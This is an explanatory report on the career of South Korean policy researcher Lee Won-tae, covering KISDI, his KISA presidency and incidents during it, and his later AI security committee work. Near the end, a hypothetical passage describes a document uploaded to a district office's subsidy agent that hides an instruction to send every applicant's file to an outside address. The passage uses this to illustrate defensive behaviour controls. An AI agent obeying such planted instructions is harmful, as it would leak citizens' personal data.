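# Lee Won-tae (이원태): career from KISDI policy researcher to KISA president and after

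## Who is Lee Won-tae, and what did he do before 2021?

Lee Won-tae (이원태), born in 1966, is a South Korean policy researcher who has studied the information society. He was a research fellow at the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) until January 2021, then president of the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a cybersecurity agency, for three years. In August 2026 he was chairing the Security Special Committee of the National AI Strategy Committee, the government body that sets AI strategy and coordinates ministries (Bang Eun-ju, 2026, *공공AX 확산, 공통 보안기준 없으면 위험*).

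Lee Won-tae is a common name in Korea, shared by a former head of Suhyup Bank, and English pages spell it Lee Won-tae, Lee Wontae or Won-Tae Lee. The safest way to identify him is by the posts he has held. Kookmin University's *Awarded the Order of Civil Merit (Red Ribbon)* (2026), for example, uses the spelling "Lee Wontae" for a former KISDI research fellow and KISA president.

### What KISDI and KISA do

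KISDI is a state-funded research institute that began in February 1985 as the Telecommunications Policy Research Center. It now studies the internet, broadcasting, radio waves and competition in the communications market. It also studies the spread of AI and data through the economy and public life, known in Korean policy as "intelligent informatization". Its staff collect statistics, compare policies at home and abroad, and publish their findings for ministries, which don't have to follow them.

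KISA allocates the country's internet addresses, manages the .kr domain and operates KrCERT/CC, the emergency response team for attacks on private-sector networks. Three agencies merged to form it in July 2009. One of them, the Korea Information Security Agency, already used the initials KISA, so "KISA" in an earlier document may refer to that narrower body. The agency's present head, Lee Sang-joong, is a former cybercrime investigator from the prosecution service who took over from Lee Won-tae in January 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sang-jung, Former Head of the Supreme Prosecutors' Office Cyber Investigation Division*. He describes KISA's purpose as "digital safety" for citizens and businesses, and names hacking and leaks of personal data as the threats underlying the international race in AI, blockchain and quantum computing.

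A KISDI researcher is responsible for analysis, while KISA's president is responsible for operations and the staff who carry them out. A poor KISDI report may lead a ministry to a bad decision some years later, after other people have had the chance to argue with it, whereas a slow response from KrCERT/CC leaves a company's network open that same day.

KISDI and KISA also belong to different parts of the government. KISDI is part of the National Research Council for Economics, Humanities and Social Sciences, which comes under the Prime Minister, and the council's board picks the institute's head. Kwangho Lee's *Professor Kwon Ho-yeol Appointed as President of the Korea Information Society Development* describes the board choosing a computer scientist from Kangwon National University as KISDI's thirteenth president. KISA comes under the Ministry of Science and ICT, and the minister proposes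 its president. In 2021, Lee Won-tae therefore moved from an institute outside the ministry to one of the ministry's own agencies.

### Training and research post

Lee took his master's degree and doctorate at Sogang University, a private university in Seoul, according to Jo's *Lee Won-tae, Research Fellow at the Korea Information Society Development Institute, Appointed*, a short notice of 8 January 2021. The notice gives neither the discipline nor the years, and the sources consulted do not give his first degree or the title of his thesis. His later work is weak evidence of his discipline, because people come to Korean information policy from law, engineering, economics and the social sciences.

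His last post at KISDI was in its Intelligent Information Society Policy Center. "Research fellow" there is a regular staff rank, not a visiting or temporary appointment. Jo does not give the year Lee joined, his earlier units or his earlier ranks. Lee was about 54 when he left, so these gaps cover much of his working life, whether at KISDI or elsewhere.

The larger gap is that the sources consulted contain no KISDI report or journal article under his name, so his arguments from those years are unknown. This is weak evidence that he wrote little, because the institute employs its fellows to publish research, and its catalogue or a Korean journal index may well list his work. The subject his center studied is much better documented.

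### The intelligent information society

The phrase "intelligent information society" (지능정보사회) entered Korean policy around 2016. In December 2016, ministries led by the science ministry issued a master plan for the country's transition to one. The plan's main tasks included an ethical and legislative framework for AI and related technologies, which gave researchers on law and social policy a role in what might otherwise have been an industrial programme.

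That same winter, Kim Yun-myung (2016) defined the intelligent information society in *지능정보사회에 대한 규범적 논의와 법정책적 대응*, an article on the legal questions the idea raised. Kim described it as a step beyond the information society, which centers on information, to an intelligent and hyperconnected society in which AI plays the key role. Kim wanted the legal discussion to start at once, because a response after AI had passed some point of singularity would be too late.

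The article is about what happens to people once algorithms run the world, or at least support its decisions. Kim thought it hard to predict how AI would change society, but was sure that neither dominating AI nor excluding it would solve much. Kim turned instead to the law, where the article is radical. Existing law presupposes a human being, so a rule about what somebody knew or intended, for example, has no obvious application to a choice made by software. Kim held that lawyers should go as far as working out what happens when AI takes the person's place in the legal system, because AI, robots and connected things were becoming new objects of law and might one day become its subjects. The article's keywords also include polarization and basic income, which suggests how broad the phrase could be in 2016.

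Parliament took a more administrative approach in the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which dates from 9 June 2020, seven months before Lee left KISDI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) administers the Act. Its first chapter sets out basic principles for an intelligent information society and the responsibilities of the state and local governments. The next chapter covers comprehensive plans, action plans to carry them out, "intelligent informatization officers" and a council where those officers consult one another. This planning chapter is unlikely to answer Kim's question about AI as a legal subject.

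On 23 December 2020 the ministry (과기정통부, 2020) announced national ethics standards for "human-centered" AI, which it had drawn up with KISDI. Their guiding value is humanity, and they consist of three principles and ten requirements for government, public bodies, companies and users at every stage from development to use. Specialists from universities, business and civic groups advised on the text. The drafters published a version on 27 November, held a public hearing on 7 December and took the result to a full meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution less than four weeks after the draft came out. That left the public little time to influence the text, although the ministry was also building on work abroad, including the OECD's AI recommendation of May 2019, in which the ministry says South Korea took a leading part.

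KISDI did this kind of work in Lee's last months there, and the subject was close to that of his center. The sources consulted do not connect him personally with the standards, and an institute's name on a government text is poor evidence that any particular staff member drafted it.

South Korea's binding law on AI, the AI Basic Act, came after he had left. It was enacted on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, places it between a European model that stresses basic rights and an American one that promotes industry, leaning somewhat towards industry. Yang observes that law usually follows technology and repairs the damage afterwards, but that with AI, governments want both to promote the industry early and to control harms that may have no precedent. Before the act, Koreans were protected partly by the Personal Information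 Protection Act, which Yang reads as giving people rights to consent and to know where AI handles their data.

Jeon (2025), in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a paper for a free-market institute, reported a continuing dispute over whether the act leaned towards promotion or regulation, and expected the subordinate rules to settle it. Companies welcomed a clearer legal standard and the promise of support, but they were unsure which of their products the act covered. They feared that a vague definition of "high-impact" AI would bring in far more systems than the drafters intended.

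Work on AI ethics continued alongside the statute. On 21 August 2026 the government published the joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a set of national ethics principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. Some of its concerns, such as changes to jobs and the weakening of human autonomy, would have been familiar in 2016. It also covers fair payment for the data and creative works used to train AI, false and manipulated information that threatens democratic decisions, and the burden on resources and the environment.

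### Posts outside the institute

By the time he left KISDI, Lee had held at least four positions elsewhere. Cho, in *Inauguration of Lee Won-tae as President of Korea Internet & Security Agency*, gives the fullest list:

- vice president of the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law
- vice president of the Korea Internet Ethics Association
- advisory member of the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's data protection authority
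- policy planning member of the Presidential Policy Planning Committee, which advised the president

Jo doesn't mention the internet ethics association but is more specific about the PIPC, where Lee sat on the Institutional Innovation Advisory Group. Lee was therefore an outside adviser to the regulator, not one of the commissioners who decide its cases.

Press reports use several English names for the AI law association. This report uses the one in PIPC's *Ko, Haksoo*, a profile of the Seoul National University law professor who was the association's president from 2020 to 2022 and later chaired the PIPC. If Lee was vice president in 2020, he served under Ko, but neither Jo nor Cho gives dates for that post or any of the other three.

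Two of the four posts were in academic societies concerned with rules of conduct, for AI and for the internet, and a third was with the regulator of personal data, a field in which KISA also works. None of them involved running a technical service or responding to an attack.

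## How did he become president of KISA, and what did he do there?

### The appointment

An executive recommendation committee recommended Lee for president of KISA, and the Minister of Science and ICT then proposed him. Jo does not name the committee's members or any other candidates. The ministry announced the appointment on 8 January 2021, and Lee's three-year term began the next day. He was inaugurated on 11 January in Naju, the southwestern city where KISA had moved its main office in 2017.

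Lee was KISA's sixth president. The agency's English history page lists the inauguration of the fifth, Kim Seok-hwan, in November 2017, so Kim held the post for a little over three years.

The ministry said it expected KISA to strengthen its core competencies at a time when digital technology was merging with manufacturing and services. The statement didn't mention hackers. A researcher on the information society was a reasonable choice for the job it described, though a security specialist would have been a more obvious choice to lead an agency with an emergency response team. Neither Jo nor Cho reports anyone raising this objection in January 2021, so there is no reply from Lee or the ministry.

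### The inaugural speech and the May briefing

Lee's inaugural speech was close to the ministry's view of the job. He spoke of KISA's role in "completing the 4th Industrial Revolution", the government's usual phrase at the time for the spread of AI, data and connected machines. He promised a digital safety net, the safe use and protection of personal data, and greater national digital competitiveness. KISA was also to realise "social value" as a public institution, manage itself in new ways and be open about how it did so. Lee said it had to win the public's trust. Cho's account of the speech contains no deadlines or figures, so it is hard to check the programme against results.

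He gave more detail on 21 May 2021, when he briefed reporters at KISA's Seoul office on digital transformation and the agency's future. Koo reports in *Korea Internet & Security Agency, "Strengthening Public-Private Cooperation"* that Lee wanted to build a system within his term that covered every stage of an attack, from prevention to recovery. Until then, KISA had mostly detected and handled incidents after they happened. Lee proposed using AI and large datasets to predict them.

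His name for this was "Hyper Security+X". It had three ingredients. "Cyber immunity" meant building protection into a service from the start, "cyber resilience" meant recovering quickly from damage, and "cyber foresight" meant predicting attacks with new technology such as AI. The vocabulary is grander than the measures that went with it, which were mostly practical:

- remote security checks of people's home computers and connected devices, under the name "My PC Care Service"
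- work with telecom companies to find weaknesses in mobile apps and help the apps' operators fix them
- more specialised university and graduate programmes in security, with on-the-job training
- an extension of KISA's response system, then centred on the Seoul area, to small companies in the regions

The regional plan had the best evidence behind it. *Log4j Issue Not Easy to Resolve* (Cha, 2021) summarises a review of the year's threats that the ministry and KISA published in December 2021. In that review, small and medium-sized companies made up 93% of ransomware victims, and 63% of victims were outside Seoul. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) In 65% of cases, recovery was difficult because the victim had no backup. Lee was also building on his predecessors' work, since KISA's history page lists ten regional support centres that opened between 2014 and July 2020.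 It lists none that opened during his term, but the page is too brief to prove that none did.

Training is one of the few areas where a source describes something Lee did himself. On 19 October 2022 he signed an agreement on training security staff with the head of the International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, which certifies security professionals. Lim, in *KISA, Training Global Cybersecurity Experts*, describes the agreement as a follow-up to a training plan for developing countries, whereas the programmes Lee had talked about in May 2021 were domestic.

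### Sharing warnings between companies

The most concrete proposal in the May briefing concerned the Cyber Threat Analysis and Sharing system (C-TAS), which KISA has run since August 2014. If an attacker sends a malicious program to one member company, that company can give KISA a sample of the program and the internet address behind it. KISA analyses such material and shares it with the other members so they can protect themselves.

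*Measures to Spread Domestic Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Yoon, Huh and colleagues, 2023) reports that members use the shared information to identify the distinguishing features of malicious programs and update their security products. They also add harmful web and IP addresses to their blocking rules. C-TAS serves the private sector, while the National Intelligence Service (NIS) runs a separate system for state bodies and the Financial Security Institute runs another for banks and payment companies.

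C-TAS depended on what its members were willing to share. Shortly before KISA changed the system, Hyun-Jin Lee and Harksu Cho (2021) identified several weaknesses in it in *한국형 사이버 위협 정보 공유 기술 및 발전 방향*. Confidentiality agreements with customers sometimes prevented members from sharing sensitive information in real time. Sharing was uneven, and the system's interface differed somewhat from international standards, which made it harder to exchange data with other systems. Both engineers worked for Wins, a security company that was building products on the technology of an alternative system, so they had a reason to emphasize these weaknesses, but they acknowledged that the alternative was still little used.

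Lee wanted C-TAS to become a joint operation between KISA and industry. He proposed a "Cybersecurity Alliance" of more than 60 companies, including data centre operators, and called it an expanded version of the existing system. Members had been receiving a general record of past threats, and Lee wanted to give them the results of large-scale threat data analysis instead. KISA would collect much more data in 2021 and improve the analysis with AI in 2022. It had already opened a security data centre for this kind of work in 2018.

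In December 2021, seven months after the briefing, KISA turned C-TAS into what it called an open system. It began sending members different material depending on their jobs, such as manager or technician, and sent urgent warnings by text message and messaging app. By the end of 2022, according to Yoon and colleagues, C-TAS had 2,161 member companies and was sharing about 425 million items of threat information.

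Those numbers are large, but Yoon and colleagues give no membership figure from before the change, so the effect of opening the system is unknown. They also don't mention Lee's alliance, whose 60 or so partners can't be compared with a count of every member. The timing and direction of the change fit what Lee had announced, but it is unclear who at KISA decided on the design.

A big membership also doesn't mean that companies are safer. Yoon and colleagues reviewed the problems of threat sharing across South Korea and found that firms like to receive information but hesitate to supply it, because they fear exposing their weaknesses or damaging their reputation. Formats also differ between companies. Somebody has to find the few relevant items, and a small company often has nobody to do it, so 425 million items may be more of a burden than a help. Yoon and colleagues suggested that the state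 pay 90% of the cost of network security equipment for small firms, which would supply threat data in return for free monitoring.

The system has remained voluntary. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes companies using it to exchange malware samples, lists of addresses to block and details of vulnerabilities.

### The Log4j vulnerability

One of the worst software flaws of Lee's term emerged in the same month that KISA opened C-TAS. It was in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Developers worldwide had built Log4j into their products, and the flaw let attackers run commands remotely on other people's machines. Repairs took so long partly because many companies didn't know which of their systems contained Log4j.

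The Apache Foundation, which maintains the program, released an update on 6 December 2021, and news of the flaw spread widely on the 10th. By Sunday the 12th the ministry had posted a notice on BohoNara, KISA's public security website, asking users to install the update. It had also sent the warning to infrastructure operators, companies with a state security certificate and corporate security chiefs, as Koo reports in *"Malware Infection Risk" Ministry of Science and ICT Urges Emergency Security Update*. On request, KISA's complaints centre explained how users could check whether they had dealt with the problem.

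KISA's advisory also suggested removing the Log4j component that made the attack possible, as a stopgap for those who couldn't update immediately. The security company Logpresso built this step into a free scanning tool, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hackers Launch Random Attacks Exploiting 'Log4j' Vulnerability*. KISA later published a technical analysis, and posted an English version, *Analysis report regarding 'Log4j'* (2022), the following September.

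This was quick work, and other people used it. Neither Koo nor Cha reports how many systems their owners repaired, so it is hard to judge how well the work protected South Korean companies. On 26 December Hong Jin-bae, the ministry official responsible for network security policy, warned that the problem would drag on. Lee does not appear in Koo's or Cha's coverage.

### The LG Uplus breach

In January 2023 hackers offered personal data from LG Uplus, one of the country's three large telecom companies, on an illegal trading site. The ministry and KISA set up an investigation team with outside experts on 11 January. Attackers then flooded the company's network with junk traffic, causing three internet outages on 29 January that lasted about 63 minutes in all, and two more on 4 February that lasted about 59 minutes. Kang reports in *The Ministry of Science and ICT Takes Action* that the ministry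 and KISA enlarged the team, which from 6 February would examine the company's defences as a whole.

The ministry presented the findings on 27 April. The hackers had data on 297,117 customers, most likely taken from a customer authentication database. LG Uplus had left the database's administrator password at its initial setting since June 2018, which would have let the hackers install malicious software and copy files out. The company also had no automatic system to detect large amounts of data leaving its network. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Only 'Initial Password' Exposed Personal Data of 297,000 People*, the investigators attributed the outages to the exposure of the company's routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. More than 68 were visible from outside, while other telecom companies kept such exposure to a minimum.

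Part of the problem was that LG Uplus spent less on security than its rivals. In 2022 it spent 29.2 billion won on information security, compared with 86 billion at SK Telecom and 102.1 billion at KT. It had 91 security staff, while the other two each had more than 300.

LG Uplus apologised again on the day of the findings and promised to invest 100 billion won in security, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Personal Information Leak' LG Uplus... "100 Billion Won Investment in Information Security"*. In July the Personal Information Protection Commission, which had analysed the leak with KISA, fined the company 6.8 billion won and added a penalty of 27 million won, The Asia Business Daily reports.

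KISA's role was to investigate, and LG Uplus was blamed, but some of the remedies applied to the government. The ministry planned to merge its detection systems for different kinds of threats into one. It also wanted a way to track hacker groups before they attacked, and fines of up to 20 million won for companies that failed to report a breach. Two years earlier, Lee had promised a system covering every stage of an attack. He now had less than nine months left in his term, and the ministry's plans suggest that much of that system was still missing.

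The "Minister Lee" who called the attacks a serious situation in February was Lee Jong-ho, the science minister. Kang quotes nothing from Lee Won-tae.

### The election commission dispute

KISA's most political controversy under Lee came in his last months. From 17 July to 22 September 2023, it checked the National Election Commission's security together with the NIS and the commission itself. The inspectors tried to hack into the commission's network and succeeded. The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Breached by 'Kim Suki'... "Hackers Can Alter Vote Count Values"* reports that they could change the record of who had voted early, add voters who didn't exist and alter stored counting results. The commission's passwords were easy to guess, and networks that should have been separate were connected. North Korean hackers had also infected one of the commission's internet computers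 around April 2021.

The commission replied the same day that election fraud by this route was "virtually impossible". It said a hacker would need many accomplices inside the commission, who would have to switch off its monitoring and swap paper ballots in front of observers. It added that Korean officials count paper ballots by hand and in public, with machines only assisting. It complained that the inspectors had left out these safeguards and that talk of manipulation would damage trust in elections. But it promised tighter access controls and new equipment before the next parliamentary election, as The Asia Business Daily's *The National Election Commission* reports.

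The two positions are compatible, because a hacker might well change a figure in the commission's computers and a recount of the paper ballots would then expose the change. The NIS later said that the check had covered only 317 of 6,400 devices, about 5%, and that it could not judge whether there had been election fraud, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Conflicting Claims by President Yoon... NIS States "Cannot Judge Election Fraud"*.

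The publicity was awkward for KISA. The results came out on 10 October, one day before a by-election for the head of Seoul's Gangseo District. A week later Cho Seung-rae, an opposition member of the parliamentary committee for science and communications, told a party meeting preparing for the annual parliamentary audit that neither KISA nor the election commission had agreed with the announcement, and that the NIS had not consulted them beforehand.

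The NIS rejected this, The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* reports. An NIS official said that the service had told KISA about the press release in advance, that KISA had attended a briefing on the final results on 13 September, and that a KISA employee was in the room on 10 October. (The briefing date is odd, since the check officially ran for another nine days.) If the official was right, KISA knew about the release beforehand, but this doesn't show that it agreed to the wording or timing, so that part of Cho Seung-rae's complaint stands. Lee, as KISA's president, was best placed to settle the question, but the article carries no statement from him or anyone else at the agency.

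### The handover

Lee's three years as president ended in early January 2024. His successor, Lee Sang-joong, took office as KISA's seventh president at a ceremony in Naju on 18 January, according to The Asia Business Daily, which spells his name Lee Sang-jung. This time the government had picked him. He was a former cybercrime investigator and had headed a cybersecurity research institute at Gumi University since May 2023.

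The ceremony is much more likely to have taken place in January than in December 2024, the date on KISA's own English history page. The newspaper was reporting an event that KISA had announced that day, while the history page is a bare list compiled later, in which one month number could easily be wrong. January also fits the length of Lee's term. A president can stay on if the successor is late, as Kim Seok-hwan seems to have done before Lee arrived, but a December handover would have kept Lee in office for eleven months beyond his three years.

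## What has he done since leaving KISA?

### University posts

Lee worked at universities after leaving KISA. In April 2026 Kookmin University, a private university in Seoul, described him as a specially appointed professor at one of its research institutes. It also listed a former research professorship in cybersecurity at Ajou University, but gave no dates for either job.

Lee very probably took the Ajou post after leaving KISA. Cho's list of the outside positions he held in January 2021 doesn't include one at Ajou, and a cybersecurity department had more reason to hire a former head of KISA than a researcher on the information society. That would put the post between January 2024 and April 2026.

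The institute belongs to Kookmin University, not to the state. The university's English page is a machine translation and has two names for the institute, "National Research Institute" and "Kookmin Research Institute". Kookmin (국민) means the people of a country, so software can translate it as "National". The Korean name is therefore probably 국민연구원 or something close to it, although no Korean source consulted confirms this.

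### The decoration

In April 2026 Lee received the Order of Service Merit (Red Stripes), or 홍조근정훈장. The order rewards public service, and Red Stripes is the third of its five classes. ZDNet Korea reported the award on 21 April. Kookmin mistranslates the name as "Order of Civil Merit (Red Ribbon)", but the Order of Civil Merit is a separate decoration.

Kookmin University said Lee received the award for helping to establish rules for information and communications technology (ICT) ahead of the AI era, strengthening the protection of personal data, and improving cybersecurity policy for the private sector. The phrase "ICT standards" in its notice probably refers to legal and ethical norms, since the fuller version a few lines later is "regulatory framework". These reasons fit both his KISDI work on norms for AI and his KISA presidency. The university didn't mention a specific law, programme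 or report, so its reasons add little to what is known about his part in any of them.

### The Security Special Committee

President Lee Jae-myung chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which launched on 8 September 2025 and soon formed eight subcommittees, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*. Lee Won-tae's Security Special Committee was not one of them. Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Kim Yun-young Appointed to National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberative Body* (2025) lists a "National Defense & Security" subcommittee among the eight, but that is a different body. Korean has different words for national security (안보) and the protection of systems and information (보안), and Lee Won-tae's committee deals with the second.

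The parent committee became a statutory body in January 2026, when the AI Basic Act took effect. By the end of May it had ten subcommittees and two special committees, Digital Today reported. ZDNet Korea called Lee the chair in a headline on 21 April, so he probably took the post between November 2025 and that date.

The special committee's formal remit is unclear, but its response to Claude Mythos gives some idea of its work. Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, found a software flaw that people had missed for 27 years. Its skill raised fears that AI could soon help attackers get past existing defences. Choi Hyo-kyung and Ahn Se-jun (2026) report in iNews24 that the National AI Strategy Committee had followed developments since the model's release, with the Security Special Committee at the centre of the effort, but they don't describe any resulting findings or warnings.

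The National Security Office also brought several ministries together and set up a joint team of technical experts to share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate quick responses, according to *South Korean Government Launches Joint Response Team for AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. On 22 May the vice chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, met the security chiefs of major financial companies and discussed how the companies could use AI to counter the new threats, according to the commission's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (2026). Lee's committee was one of several bodies working on the same problem, and the National Security Office's team seems more focused on emergency response than anything the special committee is known to have set up.

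### Finding flaws before attackers do

The parent committee's main security project is a scheme for continuously reporting and fixing vulnerabilities. The National AI Strategy Committee's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026) set out the plan on 25 February, before officials raised the alarm over Mythos.

Under the scheme, a company or public body first publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), which states which of its systems outsiders may probe and how to report what they find. Ethical hackers can then look for flaws at any time within those limits. In the next step, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the hacker reports a flaw, the organisation repairs it, and the two agree on how and when to make it public. The committee suggested 90 days as a possible deadline for repairs.

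Its case for change rests on the breaches of 2025. KISA counted 2,383 that year, up from 1,887 in 2024. SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus and the online retailer Coupang all had incidents even though they held the state's security certificate, published their security spending and had appointed a security chief. The certificate depends on a yearly check of 80 items. If a company passes in March and installs a faulty program in April, the fault may go unnoticed until the next check.

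South Korea already paid people for reporting flaws, through a reward scheme run by the science ministry and KISA. But the Network Act makes it an offence to enter someone else's network without permission, even with good intentions, so the scheme dealt mainly with products and did not cover live networks. Companies also had no duty to fix reported flaws. In 2025 the scheme received 2,525 reports and paid for 781, but only three flaws became public.

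Lee now chairs a special committee of a body that wants to overhaul a scheme KISA helped to run while he was its president. Public disclosures fell from 71 in 2020 to 12 in 2022, and he took office in January 2021. These figures don't show why disclosures fell, and the ministry shared responsibility for the scheme.

As evidence that the new approach works, the committee cited a 2016 exercise in which the US Department of Defense invited hackers to test its systems. About 1,400 signed up, and some 250 sent in reports over 24 days. Of the 1,189 reports, 138 described valid flaws. The hackers earned about $75,000 in rewards and the whole exercise cost about $150,000, while the defence secretary at the time said an ordinary outside audit would cost more than $1 million. But somebody still had to read the roughly 88% of reports that were not valid. Such reports could easily overwhelm a small company,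 so the committee wants KISA and similar bodies to receive and sort them for organisations with few staff.

The committee planned to introduce the scheme in stages:

- a pilot in the second half of 2026, perhaps with five to ten companies and public bodies, under the science ministry for the private sector and the National Intelligence Service for the public sector
- wider voluntary participation by the end of 2027, encouraged by advantages in public procurement and lower fines after a breach
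- changes to the law, as soon as possible after that, to protect ethical hackers from punishment

The pilot comes before the legal protection, which puts the hackers in an awkward position. The committee proposed to cover the gap with official interpretations of the law and a regulatory sandbox, which allows new services to be tested under relaxed or clarified rules. Participants would also agree on the limits of each test beforehand. That may be enough for a handful of well-known companies, but hackers who accidentally find personal data would probably want protection written into law.

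Choi and Ahn, writing on 31 August, describe a scheme that uses AI to find flaws continuously. In the February plan, people search for flaws and AI mostly helps to analyse and check their reports. Either the emphasis had shifted after Mythos or the reporters were summarising loosely. Choi and Ahn also write that the committee was still pursuing the pilot and the permanent scheme, but they give no results. As chair of the Security Special Committee, Lee presumably had some say in the plan, but no source consulted attributes any part of it to him. The ministry and the intelligence service would run the pilot, so he has less direct control over this work than he had over KISA's.

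### The essay of August 2026

Lee states his own views more clearly in an essay he posted on Facebook on 30 August 2026, which Bang reported that evening. In the title, he calls cybersecurity the foundation of an "intelligence-producing nation" (지능생산국가), by which he means a country that supplies AI to the world instead of only consuming it.

Lee was responding to a set of government projects, including "AI Champion" and "AI Government Lab". Civil servants were writing code with AI and using agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to connect their work to outside data and systems. Lee warned that if this spread without shared security standards and tools for checking the results, the speed of innovation could become "the speed of risk".

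He thought officials should ask more than how quickly a system could recover from an accident. They should also know who gave an AI which authority, be able to trace its decisions and actions, and be able to withdraw its authority and stop the system if it behaved strangely. He therefore thought security in general should move from controlling access to controlling behaviour, from one-off certification to constant checking, and from preventing accidents to being able to withstand them. He had used the term "cyber resilience" at KISA, but Koo's account of his 2021 programme does not include this concern with what an agent does after somebody lets it in.

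Lee named two tools for the job: an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and the management of non-human identities (NHI). An AIBOM lists what an AI system consists of, such as the model and its version, the sources of its training data, the software libraries and the outside services it uses. Managing non-human identities means keeping track of the accounts, keys and passwords that programs use to identify themselves to other programs. Each one needs a human owner, a list of permissions and a way to cancel it. Lee uses "NHI" slightly differently, to mean the "non-human actors" themselves.

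Suppose a district office builds an agent to handle childcare subsidy applications. The agent reads the documents parents upload, looks up their household in the resident register and drafts a reply for an official to sign. It uses a commercial AI model and a free library for opening documents.

If someone discovers a flaw in that library, the office can check the AIBOM's list, see that the agent contains the faulty version and replace it the same day. Many companies couldn't do this after the Log4j flaw emerged in 2021.

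The office identifies the agent by giving it its own account rather than an official's password. The account can read the register but can't change it, it expires when applications close, and a named official is responsible for it. Suppose an uploaded document contains a hidden instruction to send every applicant's file to an outside address. The agent may obey it. A system that controls only access will let the agent open the files, since its job is to read applications, but one that also controls behaviour can block the transfer because the task doesn't require sending thousands of files outside the office. The official then cancels the agent's account without interrupting anyone else's work, and uses the log to find out which files it opened.

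The tools have limits. The AIBOM doesn't protect against the hidden text, and cancelling the account won't recover files that have already leaked. If the agent leaked only two files a day, the traffic might look normal. The agent might also wrongly advise refusing a family the subsidy without breaking any rule about its behaviour, and a tired official might sign the letter without noticing the mistake.

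### Security as industrial policy

Lee's practical case for controlling agents is good, although Bang reports no incident or figure that Lee used to support it. The parent committee's work supplies some of the evidence. The breaches at certified companies support his point about constant checking. For resilience, the best Korean example is the September 2025 fire at the state data centre in Daejeon, which began when a worker was moving lithium-ion batteries. The committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향* (2026) reports that the fire stopped 709 government systems and that full recovery took 95 days. Preventing attacks would not have kept those services running, because no hacker was involved.

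His focus on behaviour works better as an addition to access control than as a replacement for it. Two of the three things he wants officials to be able to do are grant and withdraw authority, and both are forms of access control. In the subsidy office, the narrow permissions on the agent's account limit the damage it can do before anyone has to judge whether its behaviour is strange.

Lee also argues in the essay that cybersecurity is a core industrial policy as well as a national security strategy. He wants Korea to count its security companies' ability to discover and respond to new attacks as part of its capacity to produce AI. He says spending on AI security should rise along with spending on AI, and the government should use public procurement and trials to create a market in which Korean security technology can grow.

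His writing about sovereignty gives this some support. A country that wants to control its own AI and keep essential services running in a crisis has reason to worry that a foreign supplier could withdraw support or refuse an inspection. But this is an argument for suppliers the state can rely on and inspect, and some of them could be foreign. A Korean company can also sell a weak product, and guaranteed government customers might give it less reason to improve. Bang reports no comparison of Korean and foreign tools and no estimate of what the preference would cost.

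The February roadmap would make better use of procurement by rewarding companies that run a vulnerability disclosure policy, which makes the buyer safer whatever the seller's nationality. HackerOne, an American company that runs the world's largest platform for ethical hackers, was consulted on the roadmap.

Lee's claim about spending is hard to test because Bang's article has no figure for how much of the government's AI budget should go to security. In March 2026, the government disclosed AI budgets of 9.9 trillion won for 741 projects, according to Digital Today. The article also has no evidence for Lee's claim that security will make Korean AI more trusted abroad. This is plausible, since a bank or hospital has good reason to ask how a supplier protects its systems, but buyers also care about price and performance.

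### Autumn 2026

Nine days after the essay, the parent committee marked its first anniversary by promising to make security a basic principle at every stage of AI, from development to operation. Lee had asked for much the same thing when he wrote that security must be included at the design stage. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*, reports that the Security Special Committee would draw up a "K-AI cybersecurity framework" that works with international systems. Such a framework could supply the shared standards Lee wanted. It might also work against the protected domestic market he had in mind, because common standards make it easier for an agency to switch to a foreign product.

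Money Today (2026) lists two special committee chairs among those at the anniversary event but doesn't name them. Lee was probably one of them.

On 1 October the parent committee held a seminar on calls from American technology companies to slow AI development. Its standing vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, accepted that the risks had grown but argued that South Korea needed safe frontier AI of its own to become one of the top three AI powers. Park reports in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (2026) that the committee's answer was to keep building and to speed up verification and control. In August, Lee had similarly rejected the idea that security was a cost that slowed innovation. This approach works only if verification and control can keep up with the models, and neither Lee nor Ha explained what should happen if they can't.

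Park does not quote anything from Lee at the seminar. Bang's article of 30 August is the latest source consulted that names Lee as chair, and no source consulted reports that he changed posts up to early December 2026.
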